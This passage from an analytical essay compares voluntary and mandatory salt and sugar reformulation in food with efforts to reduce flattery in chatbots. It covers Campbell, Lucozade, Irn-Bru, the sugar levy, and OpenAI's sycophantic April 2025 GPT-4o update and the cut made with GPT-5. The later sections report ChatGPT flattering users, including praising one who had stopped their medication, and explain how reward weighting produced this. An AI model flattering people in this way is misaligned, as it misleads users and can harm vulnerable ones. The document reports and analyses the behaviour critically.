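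Salt levels in supermarket food then hardly changed. Bandy, Hollowell and colleagues, in *Changes in the salt content of packaged foods sold in supermarkets*, matched the salt content of products from 395 brands with sales data for 2015 to 2020. The average salt content fell by 4.2% and the total amount of salt sold by 6.7%, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. Among the top five companies in each of nine categories, the amount of salt sold fell in 26 cases and rose in 19, as one would expect if companies were acting independently.

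The Queen Mary researchers blame the handover to industry. They calculate that continuing the programme would have cut intake by a further 1.45 g a day between 2014 and 2018 and prevented more than 38,000 deaths. But daily intake had been falling by only about 0.16 g a year, or about 0.65 g over four years. The 1.45 g figure seems to be the gap between actual intake in 2018 and the level it would have reached on the old trend. It therefore depends on the rise after 2014 being real and on companies being able to keep up the old pace. Sustain's *Salt reduction programme is no longer fit for purpose* (2023) notes that one of the researchers, Graham MacGregor, also chaired Action on Salt, which campaigns for compulsory targets.

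The timing does not fit their explanation well either. Their figures show intake falling until 2014, three years after the handover, while the official series shows no statistically significant change since 2008/09, two years before it. Gressier and colleagues do cite an analysis by Laverty and colleagues that found a larger fall from 2004 to 2010 than from 2011 onwards, which gives some support for a slowdown under the Deal. The surveys are too small to date the change to within a few years.

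Another possibility is that companies had already made the easy cuts. *Why salt reduction is getting harder for food makers* (2026), in the trade publication BakeryandSnacks, takes this view in discussing bread. The explanation is plausible for bread, where more than three-quarters of products had met their targets by 2018, but less convincing for meat products and sauces, where only 50 to 60% had. Comparable cheeses and processed meats also differ widely in salt content, so makers of the saltier ones evidently had room to cut. Technical limits probably slowed progress in some categories, but companies also faced little pressure in the categories where they could have done more.

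### The programme in 2026

Britain still relies on voluntary salt targets. The government published its fifth set in 2020, to be met by 2024. The UK government's *Salt reduction targets for 2024* lists the earlier sets, from 2006, 2009, 2011 and 2014. The fifth set had 108 targets, covering restaurants and takeaways as well as groceries. Bandy, Amies-Cull and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets*, estimate that meeting them all would have lowered salt intake by 1.12 g a day. Companies missed the targets, according to The Medical Republic's *Is our salt reduction program working?*, and it is unclear whether the government will set new ones.

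Food companies describe faster progress. The Food and Drink Federation, the manufacturers' trade body, reported in June that its members' products put 18% less salt into the British market than in 2021, according to Food & Drink Technology's *FDF urges mandatory reporting as reformulation accelerates* (2026). The figure covers the total salt in products sold, which would also fall if members sold less food. In the data for 2015 to 2020, lower sales accounted for 37% of the decline in salt sold. There is also no recent measure of how much salt people eat. Euronews (2026) was still using the 8.4 g figure in January, and Action on Salt's *National Diet and Nutrition Survey (NDNS) 2019 to 2023* describes a new urine survey as still under way.

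The government now plans to make large food businesses report how healthy their sales are, and then to set compulsory targets. In a written answer to Parliament titled *Food*, the minister Merron (2026) said that the policy should cover salty foods but gave no estimate of its effect on salt intake. The targets will apply to the overall healthiness of sales, so a company could presumably meet them by cutting sugar without cutting salt.

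Progress has been slow. In March, *Healthier Food Targets and Reporting (HFTR)* (Chaudhary, Cooper and Holmes, 2026) reported to the board of the Food Standards Agency that ministers had neither chosen a regulator nor provided funding. On 12 November, 68 health organisations and experts complained that the government had not even published its consultation (Obesity Health Alliance, *Health Experts Warn Government is Running Out of Time*, 2026). They argued that compulsory rules would let businesses compete on equal terms.

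Some companies want such rules too. In September, Danone, Premier Foods and three other manufacturers promised to publish data on their healthy sales from next year and asked the government to require the same of every food business, according to Retail Times' *Food and drink manufacturers lead push for world-first healthy food sales reporting* (2026). One would expect this of companies that are willing to change but worried about rivals that are not. The promise also demands little of them, since they already hold the data and have agreed only to report it. Few others have followed voluntarily. Food Foundation's *The State of the Nation's Food Industry spotlight report 2026* (2026) found that only one of 42 companies had set a new target for healthy sales in the past year.

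### Gradual steps, common targets or the threat of a law

Nobody knows how much salt Britons would have eaten without the programme. *Estimated reductions in cardiovascular and gastric cancer disease burden through salt policies* (Kypridemos, Guzman-Castillo and colleagues, 2017) compared actual policy with a scenario in which intake stayed at its 2003 level. This assumption may overstate the programme's effect, since people had been adding less salt at the table since at least 1997. Companies might also have cut some salt anyway as customers became more concerned about their health.

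*Target Salt 2025*, a 2014 review of national programmes, lists cuts of 20 to 30% in the salt in bread in Britain, Canada, New Zealand and Ireland. This suggests that success did not depend on anything peculiar to Britain, but it cannot show what happens without a programme, because all four countries had one. All the countries that had demonstrated an effect had set targets for salt in food. This is modest evidence for common targets, although a government that sets targets may also be more likely to measure the results.

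The evidence for gradual steps comes more from the blind taste trials than from the British record, because Britain has no sudden cut of the same size to compare with. The record does show that companies removed a fifth or more of the salt from most processed food, and that shoppers undid only a small part of the reduction by switching products. It doesn't show whether shoppers stayed because the steps were small, because rival brands were changing too, or because they cared more about price and habit than about salt.

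After 2011, the government kept publishing common targets that companies could meet in small steps, but salt in supermarket food barely fell between 2015 and 2020. Gradual, common targets were therefore not enough by themselves. A likely reason is that companies were under less pressure to meet them, though they may also have had few easy cuts left. A joint promise by chatbot developers to reduce flattery could fail in the same way if a company lost nothing by ignoring it.

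Britain threatened to regulate salt but never did, so its record cannot show how well a law would have worked. South Africa passed a law that set compulsory limits for a wide range of foods from 2016 and stricter ones from 2019. *Reducing excess salt in our food would be a much-needed triumph*, an opinion article in the political magazine The House, credits those limits with a huge fall in salt intake, even though the government did not check whether companies complied. The article argues for similar rules in Britain, so its account needs independent support. If it is right, a credible law can achieve much of what publicity and monthly surveys achieved in Britain.

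## Sugar cuts in Britain and food makers that changed recipes alone

In 2016 the British government launched a voluntary programme to reduce sugar in food and announced a tax on sugary soft drinks. The tax had far more effect. Around the same time, some well-known brands changed their recipes sharply while rivals kept theirs. Sales of the changed products give some idea of what a company loses by acting alone, which the national salt figures do not.

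### A voluntary target and a tax

Under the sugar reduction programme, officials asked companies to cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in ten kinds of food that children eat a lot of, such as biscuits, breakfast cereals and yogurt. Like the salt programme, it set common targets. Officials published the largest companies' results, but companies that did nothing faced no penalty. The tax, the Soft Drinks Industry Levy, applies to drinks with added sugar and took effect in April 2018.

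The UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022) gives the final figures for the programme and figures for the levy over the same years. The figures cover food and drink that people bought in shops, with averages weighted by sales.

| Change from 2015 to 2020 | Foods in the voluntary programme | Drinks covered by the levy |
|---|---|---|
| Average sugar content | −3.5% | −46% |
| Amount of food or drink sold | +8.1% | +21.3% |
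| Total sugar sold | +7.1% | −34.3% |

The 3.5% figure somewhat understates what food makers did. People bought more chocolate in 2020, partly because the pandemic kept them at home, and this pushed up the average sugar content. If people had bought the same mix of foods as in 2015, the fall would have been about 6.4%, still only a third of the target. In cafés, restaurants and takeaways, sugar content fell by 0.2% between 2017 and 2020.

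The 46% for drinks also includes the effect of shoppers switching to diet versions, but new recipes contributed a lot. According to the UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025), about 65% of the drinks that had contained more than 5 g of sugar per 100 ml were below that level by 2019. So many drinks were exempt from the levy that it raised £240 million in its first year, against a forecast of £520 million. Average sugar content has stayed low, and in 2024 it was 47% below its 2015 level.

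### How the thresholds worked

At first, companies paid nothing on drinks with less than 5 g of sugar per 100 ml, 18p a litre on those with 5 g to just under 8 g, and 24p a litre on those with 8 g or more. The Institute for Fiscal Studies gives the current rates as 19.4p and 25.9p.

Suppose a drink contained 10 g of sugar per 100 ml. A company that cut this to 8.5 g still paid 24p a litre in tax. A cut to 7.9 g saved 6p a litre, and a cut to 4.9 g saved the full 24p. A further cut to 3 g saved nothing more. Companies therefore had a strong reason to go just below 5 g and little reason to stop earlier or go further. In 2025, by the government's estimate, drinks with 4.5 to 4.9 g made up 11% of soft drink sales.

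The levy also encouraged sudden cuts. Companies could have used the two years' notice to lower sugar gradually, but each new recipe costs money, and most intermediate recipes would have saved no tax. The next change requires smaller cuts. From January 2028 the lower threshold will be 4.5 g, so a drink with 4.9 g will need to lose only about 10% of its sugar to avoid the levy. A government could move a whole market in small steps by continuing to lower the threshold this way.

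In the game between two developers, the levy is a penalty for holding out, and it also made holdouts' products more expensive. Regular colas kept enough sugar to be taxed. In the year to January 2019, the volume sold fell by 22% while spending on them rose by 1.9%, according to A.G. Barr's *Annual Report and Accounts 2019* (2019), so the average price per litre must have risen by about 31%. A company that had cut its sugar could therefore charge less than a sweeter rival, an advantage no drinks maker could count on before 2018.

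### Why drinks and foods are hard to compare

Some of the gap between 3.5% and 46% comes from how hard sugar is to replace in different products, rather than from tax. A drinks maker can swap sugar for a sweetener that adds almost no bulk. In a chocolate bar, sugar makes up much of the weight, which something else must replace. Chocolate lost only 0.9% of its sugar and sweets 2.8%, and officials attributed such small cuts to sugar's role in these products. Breakfast cereals lost 14.9% and yogurts 13.5%, though neither was taxed.

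Drinks outside the levy make a fairer comparison. Bottled milk drinks were exempt and had a voluntary target of cutting sugar by 20% by 2021. Their added sugar fell by 29.7% between 2017 and 2020. Sustain's *Calls for government action as sugar reduction target missed* points out that the government had warned their makers it would extend the levy to them if they missed the target. Fruit juice was also exempt, but its target was only 5%, and its sugar content fell by less than 3%. The sugar in juice comes from the fruit, so companies cannot easily replace it.

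The milk drinks suggest that a believable threat can work about as well as a tax, provided companies have a substitute for sugar. Salt reduction in Britain was also fastest while the government was hinting at regulation. For chatbots, much depends on whether better advice or ordinary friendliness can replace flattery as easily as sweeteners replace sugar in a drink.

### Campbell's soup

Campbell, the American soup company, did well at first with less salt. In 2006 it launched 32 lower-sodium soups, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Campbell to roll out 40 new or revised soups* (2007) reported that the company expected them to bring in $300 million to $350 million that financial year. Customers who didn't want less salt could ignore these soups.

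Later, in 2010, Campbell cut the sodium in a serving of its Select Harvest range from 800 mg to 480 mg, according to WHYY's *Campbell’s to increase sodium levels in some of its soups*. That 40% reduction is several times the just-noticeable difference. Campbell also advertised its salt cuts. *Pass the salt*, in Maclean's, describes a commercial in which a factory worker stood waist-deep in the salt that the company had removed.

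In July 2011 Campbell's incoming chief executive, Denise Morrison, announced that the company would put salt back into all 31 Select Harvest soups to improve their taste, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Campbell’s to add salt back into Select Harvest soups* (2011). Many rose to 650 mg, restoring about half of what the company had taken out. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Campbell's CEO* (2011) quoted one stock analyst as saying that "low sodium was overdone".

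The sales figures only weakly support that view. Maclean's reported that sales fell 5% in one quarter, but this was for all of Campbell's American soup, including recipes that had not changed. Shoppers were also short of money after the recession. *Campbell Soup vows to hold line* (2011), a news story that survives as an anonymous repost, says Campbell also raised prices and cut back promotions in 2011. Any of these could have reduced sales, and so could advertising that drew attention to the missing salt. If taste was the main cause, sales of Select Harvest should have recovered once the salt returned, but the reports from July 2011 came too early to show whether they did.

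A week after the announcement, the Campbell Soup Company said in *Campbell continues to provide consumers with an array of lower sodium choices* (2011) that it would keep selling 90 lower-sodium soups, and Morrison called the earlier cuts "absolutely the right thing". In effect, the company went back to letting customers choose. Campbell Canada had meanwhile lowered sodium gradually over seven years. Its nutrition manager said that this gave people time to adjust, and that a cut achieves nothing if they stop eating the soup or add salt themselves.

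### Lucozade

Lucozade Energy, a British glucose drink, is a clearer case. In 2016 its maker, Lucozade Ribena Suntory, announced that it would cut the sugar in all its drinks to avoid the coming levy. The Grocer, a trade magazine, reported that the orange flavour would go from 13 g of sugar per 100 ml to 4.5 g, a cut of 65%, and the original flavour from 8.7 g to 4.5 g. The new drink reached shops in April 2017, a year before the levy began.

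The company could not have made this change quietly, because some people with diabetes drink Lucozade to treat low blood sugar and need to know how much glucose it contains. In a public notice, *Lucozade Energy is changing*, Lucozade Ribena Suntory warned that old and new bottles might be on the shelf side by side. Customers could compare the two directly, and within weeks Gander (2017) reported in *'It tastes nasty'* that dozens had complained online.

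Lucozade's sales volume fell 7.6% in the year to 9 September 2017, which included about five months of the new recipe, according to The Grocer. Later figures put the fall over a year at 18.9% by volume and 18.6% by value, a loss of £62.6 million. The Grocer reported that Red Bull had overtaken Lucozade as Britain's biggest energy drink.

Lucozade's volume and value fell by almost the same percentage, so its average price per litre barely moved and price cannot explain the lost sales. Nor can a shrinking market, because sales of standard Red Bull rose by £20.5 million and standard Monster by £19.4 million. Both had kept their full-sugar recipes, and neither was taxed yet. Even if all that extra money came from former Lucozade drinkers, it would account for less than two-thirds of the loss. Some probably came from elsewhere, since low-calorie Monster was also growing fast and energy drinks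 were evidently popular that year.

Taste is therefore the most likely cause of most of the loss, though the publicity may have added to it. Lucozade Energy is also the closest of these cases to the unilateral cut in the game. It lost about a fifth of its volume after removing half to two-thirds of its sugar while its main rivals changed nothing. That is a serious loss, but the brand kept about four-fifths of its sales after a change that many drinkers could taste at once.

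The company's total sales fell by less than Lucozade Energy's. The Grocer's *The decline of Britain’s biggest energy drink brand* gives a smaller loss for Lucozade Energy, £43.8 million, and reports that Lucozade Zero and Lucozade Sport gained £10.9 million between them. The Grocer's *LRS sees 6% UK sales fall after Lucozade Energy reformulation* reports that total sales in the company's 2017 accounts fell by 6%, from £445.1 million to £418.4 million.

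Suntory kept the sugar low, and its British drinks now average 3.7 g per 100 ml, according to the Food and Drink Federation. The sales director said the change had "future-proofed" the company's brands, and six years later the company tried to improve the taste without restoring the sugar. SLR's *New look and taste for Lucozade Energy* describes a "zingier" recipe that took 18 months to develop and drew on 6,500 consumers' opinions. It would have been cheaper to do this work before the first change. Waiting for drinkers to get used to the taste might not have helped, since the Sweet Tooth trial found no such adaptation.

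### Irn-Bru

In January 2018, three months before the levy, A.G. Barr cut the sugar in Irn-Bru, Scotland's best-known soft drink, from 10.3 g to 4.7 g per 100 ml in one step. BeverageDaily's *A.G. Barr* (2018) reported wide media coverage and a backlash from some consumers, and the company said the sugar reduction had cost far more than a normal recipe change.

Yet regular Irn-Bru's share of the volume of fizzy drinks sold in Britain rose by 4.2% that year, and A.G. Barr's revenue grew by 5.6%. Factors other than customers' acceptance of the new recipe could also explain this growth. The company had chosen to put volume ahead of price while the market adjusted to the levy, the summer was the hottest on record, and a shortage of carbon dioxide left some competitors short of stock. In its *Interim results for the six months ended 28 July 2018* (2018), A.G. Barr called the separate effects "extremely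 difficult to disaggregate".

In July 2019 A.G. Barr warned that profits would be 20% lower than expected, and its shares fell by about a quarter. Gard (2019), in *AG Barr Shares Plunge on Profit Warning*, reported that poor sales of some reduced-sugar drinks were partly to blame, along with wet weather. Revenue for the year fell by 8.4%.

A.G. Barr's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020* (2020) attributes Irn-Bru's lower sales to the company's decision to raise the drink's price back towards its competitors' level. For Rubicon juice drinks and Rockstar, an energy drink, it lists customers' response to new recipes as one of several causes. The company had an obvious interest in blaming price, but it admitted that new recipes had hurt these two brands, which makes its account of Irn-Bru more believable. The value of Irn-Bru's sales was also growing again by the last quarter, even though the company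 had not restored the sugar in regular Irn-Bru.

In December 2019, A.G. Barr launched Irn-Bru 1901, a premium version made from an old recipe and sweetened only with sugar. It later became a permanent product, according to the company's *IRN-BRU 1901 makes sweet return*. Like Campbell, A.G. Barr sold the stronger taste separately to the people who cared most about it.

The levy probably explains part of the difference between Irn-Bru and Lucozade. When Irn-Bru changed its recipe, the colas that might have taken its customers were about to become much more expensive, whereas Lucozade's rivals went untaxed for a year after it changed. But Irn-Bru was also cheap that year and has unusually loyal drinkers. Rockstar ran into trouble over its recipe when the levy was already in force, which is a reason for caution about crediting the levy. People who buy energy drinks may also be harder to keep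 after a change in taste.

### Companies that changed recipes quietly

Between March 2013 and 2014, a Danish supermarket chain changed the recipes of eight of its own-brand products without telling customers. Researchers led by Jørgen Dejgård Jensen then analysed the sales (University of Copenhagen, 2017). *Reducing calorie sales from supermarkets* separates the direct effect of each new recipe on the calories sold from the effect of any resulting change in what people bought.

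| Product | Direct effect of new recipe on calories sold | Change in sales revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise | −8.2% | +0.4% |
| Carrot buns | −4.9% | +0.4% (not significant) |
| Fruit yoghurt | −3.9% | +0.1% (not significant) |
| Yoghurt bread | −3.2% | −0.5% (not significant) |
| Whole-grain rolls | −2.7% | −0.1% |
| Toasting buns | −2.3% | −0.5% |
| Rye bread with pumpkin seeds | −0.5% | +0.7% (not significant) |
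| Chocolate muesli | −0.5% | +2.2% (not significant) |

The chain's largest fall in revenue was 0.5%, and the product with the largest cut in calories sold slightly better than before. Shoppers could have switched to other brands, so this tested what happens when one company changes its recipes alone. But the test was easy, because the cuts were small and shoppers can't taste calories directly. A mayonnaise with less fat may differ less noticeably from the original than a drink with half the sugar.

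British supermarkets made much larger cuts to their own brands. Lidl cut the sugar in three kinds of cookie by 21 to 25% in March 2020, and Aldi cut it in two breakfast cereals by 22 to 27% the following month. Sainsbury's own-brand soft drinks had 71% less sugar by 2020 than in 2015. None of these cuts caused an outcry like the one over Lucozade. These examples come from the government's final report on sugar, which doesn't give sales for each product, so some of the cookies may have lost customers without anyone outside Lidl knowing.

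### How much the cases can show

The best-known cases are a poor sample of all recipe changes. Newspapers report when a national drink tastes different, but not when a supermarket's cookies have slightly less sugar and sell as well as before. Companies also have a reason not to publicize successful changes. Watson (2011), in *The uncomfortable truth about Campbell's salt u-turn*, wrote that many food makers reduced salt "by stealth" because announcing it did not raise sales and could lower them. She added that big brands were criticized while many smaller companies went on selling very salty food unnoticed.

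This makes acting alone look riskier than it is, but other omissions make it look safer. If a company quietly cuts salt, loses customers and puts the salt back, it leaves no public record either. The government's report on sugar includes 55 case studies that companies sent in after officials invited them to highlight their successes, so failed recipe changes are unlikely to appear there.

The evidence about acting alone is weak, because there are so few cases and the famous ones have no comparison group. It does fit the taste trials. A brand can lose many customers if it makes a large, sudden and well-publicised cut while sweeter rivals are on the same shelf, as Lucozade did. The Danish chain made small cuts alone and lost almost no revenue. Neither case can show whether a company can reach a large cut through many small ones while its rivals keep their recipes the same. Campbell Canada tried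 something like this with salt, and Jordans, a British cereal maker, did so with sugar. Jordans began lowering sugar in 2012 and cut it by 14% between 2014 and 2020. But the companies' accounts describe the recipes but not how many customers they kept.

A chatbot developer could make small cuts as the Danish chain did, but would find it harder to keep them quiet because users compare their experiences online. Lucozade's maker spent 18 months improving the taste only after it had lost customers, which suggests testing the replacement thoroughly before the first large cut.

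## ChatGPT's flattering update and the retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI has both raised and cut flattery in ChatGPT, each time for hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025 it released an update that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. That August it cut flattery by about two-thirds in one step, and many users protested. These events are the closest chatbot parallel to the Lucozade case, although OpenAI has published much less about its users than food companies have about their sales.

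### The update of April 2025

ChatGPT's default model at the time was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024 and updated several times since. By early 2025 the company was judging updates partly by how many people came back to ChatGPT each day or week. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which describes how the company chose the April update.

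Engineers made many candidate versions, each with a slightly different training recipe, and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to randomly chosen users and comparing their behaviour. The winner was a version staff called HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

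The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and said it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test and finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Its *Model Release Notes* described the new version as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes".

Users immediately mocked the update. When one asked whether a café selling soggy cereal was a good idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other replies were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) says ChatGPT praised a user for speaking their truth after they reported stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls.

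By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. As a stopgap, that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The new wording, which Willison published, told the model to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, and by Tuesday afternoon free users had it back, Fortune reported.

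The A/B test and the public reaction may both be accurate, even though they seem to conflict. An A/B test measures the average user's response, while people have more reason to post about an absurd compliment, which makes a good joke, than about one they enjoyed. A developer could therefore gain users on average from more flattery while its reputation suffers.

The test is still weak evidence that flattery itself brought people back. HH also handled memory and technical problems differently from the previous version, and users may have liked those changes. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters say how large the difference in return rates was. OpenAI withdrew HH too soon to learn whether people would have tired of the praise.

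### Why HH flattered so much

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It gave more detail a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. For the April update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

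A small change in the weights can change which answer scores higher. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the weights are 80% for the main signal and 20% for the thumbs signal, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If they are 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

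OpenAI also said that several changes had each looked beneficial when tested alone but may have caused the flattery in combination. None of its launch tests measured flattery, even though it had published guidelines against sycophancy and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. A developer that changes flattery in small steps would need such a test after every step, because changes that look harmless individually can add up to a large one.

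These explanations come from OpenAI itself. Georgetown Law noted three months later that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

The version that OpenAI restored, which dated from late March and which staff called GG, also had this problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

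OpenAI had thus raised flattery in at least two steps, and withdrew only the second. People may have got used to the flattery in GG, or the increase in that version may have been too small to attract ridicule. Both explanations are guesses, because OpenAI did not publish a flattery score for each version. If either is right, a developer could drift towards more flattery without many users objecting, just as it could gradually reduce it.

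GG remained the default model into the summer. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. Flattery was only one of the complaints against ChatGPT, but the lawsuits suggest that a large company gains something from cutting it. The game between two developers set this benefit at 1.

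### The sudden cut of August 2025

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored the model's replies for flattery on conversations like those of real users, then used the scores as a reward signal.

| Measure of flattery | GPT-4o | GPT-5's main model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a fixed set of test messages | 0.145 | 0.052 | −64% |
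| How common it was in real replies, free users | not given | not given | −69% |
| How common it was in real replies, paying users | not given | not given | −75% |

The cut in flattery on the test messages was about as large as the 65% sugar cut in orange Lucozade. If people start to notice changes in flattery at about 10%, as they do with salt in water, OpenAI could have reached the same level in ten steps without users noticing. But nobody knows whether that figure applies to flattery, and OpenAI both defined and scored flattery itself.

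OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) acknowledged that reducing flattery can make users less satisfied, but said that other improvements made up for it. With web search on, for instance, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error.

OpenAI gave users no time to adjust when it replaced GPT-4o and four other models with GPT-5 all at once. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called the response the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. People complained on social media that the new model felt colder and harsher, according to Fortune (2025), and Altman admitted that "we totally screwed up some things on the rollout".

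Some of the anger had other causes. GPT-5 used an automatic switch that sent each question to a faster or a more careful model. According to The Decoder, Altman said a fault in the switch had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" for part of the launch period. Paying users also objected to limits on the more careful model, which OpenAI then raised. The volume of complaints therefore does not measure how much people missed the flattery.

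Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. About a week after launching GPT-5, it also made the new model warmer, adding phrases such as "Good question" and "Great start". OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in flattery, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. That result depends on how the tests treat such phrases, since praising a poor question is mild flattery. Some users disliked the warmer version too.

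Like Campbell after its salt cuts, OpenAI put back part of what customers said they missed and offered a choice of products. But Campbell restored about half the salt, whereas OpenAI says it restored warmth without the flattery.

### "Code Orange" and the personality settings

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", the middle of OpenAI's three levels of urgency. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he told all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

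This is the most direct evidence that OpenAI believed the change was driving users away. The managers could see figures that outsiders could not. But the safer chatbot differed from GPT-4o in much more than flattery, and in the message as reported, Turley does not explain how he separated the chatbot's effect from that of stronger rivals.

That month Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. The company had launched GPT-5 with four optional personalities (Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd) and said all four met its standard on flattery. Users could now also pick styles such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and they later got separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji.

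These settings let a developer keep a cooler default without losing every user who dislikes it. But users who can turn the warmth back up may not get used to the default, just as people who add salt at the table may not get used to less salty food. That matters if the setting also adds false agreement, but a setting can add warmth without it.

Competition intensified after Google released its Gemini 3 model in November. In early December, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he also wanted to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks.

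His memo also referred to user signals, which are records of the answers people prefer when ChatGPT shows them two. According to passages from the Journal's story in ziyunli's notes, GPT-4o owed much of its appeal to training on these signals, although early versions trained heavily on them had barely improved at science or reasoning. So when a competitor pulled ahead, OpenAI turned again to the kind of data that can reward flattery. People at the time attributed Google's advantage to what Gemini could do. A developer may therefore be tempted to add flattery even when its rival is winning for other reasons.

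### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now had the warmth and creative abilities people had asked for. According to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, staff said in internal meetings that they were also removing GPT-4o because they had found it hard to contain its potential for harm and wanted to move people to safer models. By then a judge had ruled that 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harms involving ChatGPT should be heard together.

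The 0.1% may still be many people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put it at about 100,000, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its more than 800 million weekly users, the number would be over 800,000.

The percentage also understates how popular GPT-4o was among those who could choose it. Only people paying at least $20 a month had access, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If, hypothetically, 5% of users paid, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. The percentage also excludes anyone who cancelled in August because GPT-4o had been removed.

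The 2% were a small group, but the protests made them look larger. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, and when Altman appeared on a live podcast that February, one of the hosts said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Some users built their own copies through the API, OpenAI's service for programmers, where the model was still available. The loss was serious for people like the man who told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide.

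OpenAI handled this removal more gradually than the first. Paying users could use both models for six months and then got two weeks' notice, and business customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April. By the time GPT-4o was removed, most people had moved to newer models. This somewhat supports keeping an old version available while customers get used to the new one, though most free users had no such period and went straight to GPT-5.

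### Small changes in later models

After August 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's tone mostly through small updates. Its release notes describe these changes to the fast models that most people use:

| Date | Model | Change in tone |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | More conversational, better at adapting to context |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 | Fewer caveats and overly declarative phrases |
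| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | More natural in everyday conversation |

The January update made the model chattier, and another less than three weeks later made it more restrained, so this was not a steady reduction. The notes give no flattery scores, so it is unclear whether the model of May 2026 flattered more or less than the original GPT-5. They do show that a developer can adjust tone every few weeks, far more often than a food company can change a recipe.

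GPT-6 reached ChatGPT's ordinary chats on 7 October 2026. Its entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describes interactive charts and calculators and answers that begin while the model is still thinking, but does not mention warmth or flattery. These abilities could easily have mattered more than tone to users who left for a rival or came back from one that month.

### Whether users left

These events could mean that reducing flattery drove users away, or that a small group of attached users complained loudly while nearly everyone else stayed.

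ChatGPT kept growing, from 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to 800 million by that November. During the backlash, Altman told The Verge that it was "hitting a new high of users every day", as quoted by OODA Loop. He had an interest in saying so, but a mass departure would have been hard to hide.

ChatGPT's growth then slowed. OpenAI missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Techmeme's *Sources*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. The Information's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target* indicates that ChatGPT was close to that number by the following summer. So it gained about 300 million weekly users in the seven months to November 2025 and fewer than 200 million in the next eight or so.

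ChatGPT's user total can grow even if reducing flattery leaves it with fewer users than it would otherwise have had. If the total would have grown by 10% with the old level of flattery but grew by only 6% after the cut, ChatGPT would have almost 4% fewer users than it could have had. The loss in the game between two developers is also relative to what would otherwise have happened, so it can't be determined from published totals.

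Data from people's phones are less favourable. In *ChatGPT hits a soft patch*, Grant used figures from the research company Apptopia to show that the app's number of daily users stopped growing in early September 2025. Those who remained opened it less often and spent less time in it. Apptopia reported that American users averaged 28 minutes a day on 30 July, just before GPT-5 was released, and 20.5 minutes by the autumn, a fall of 27%. Among the youngest adults, the average fell by 42%, from 31 minutes to 18.

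One would expect this if people had lost a chatty companion, but the comparison starts from the 30 July peak, which exaggerates the decline. VOI's *ChatGPT Experiences Decreased Number Of Users And Daily Downloads On Mobile Devices* reports a 22.5% fall since July, using the same company's data. Daily user numbers also levelled off about a month after GPT-5 arrived, and people leaving in anger would probably have gone sooner. Less time in the app isn't always bad for the user or the company, since concise answers save time.

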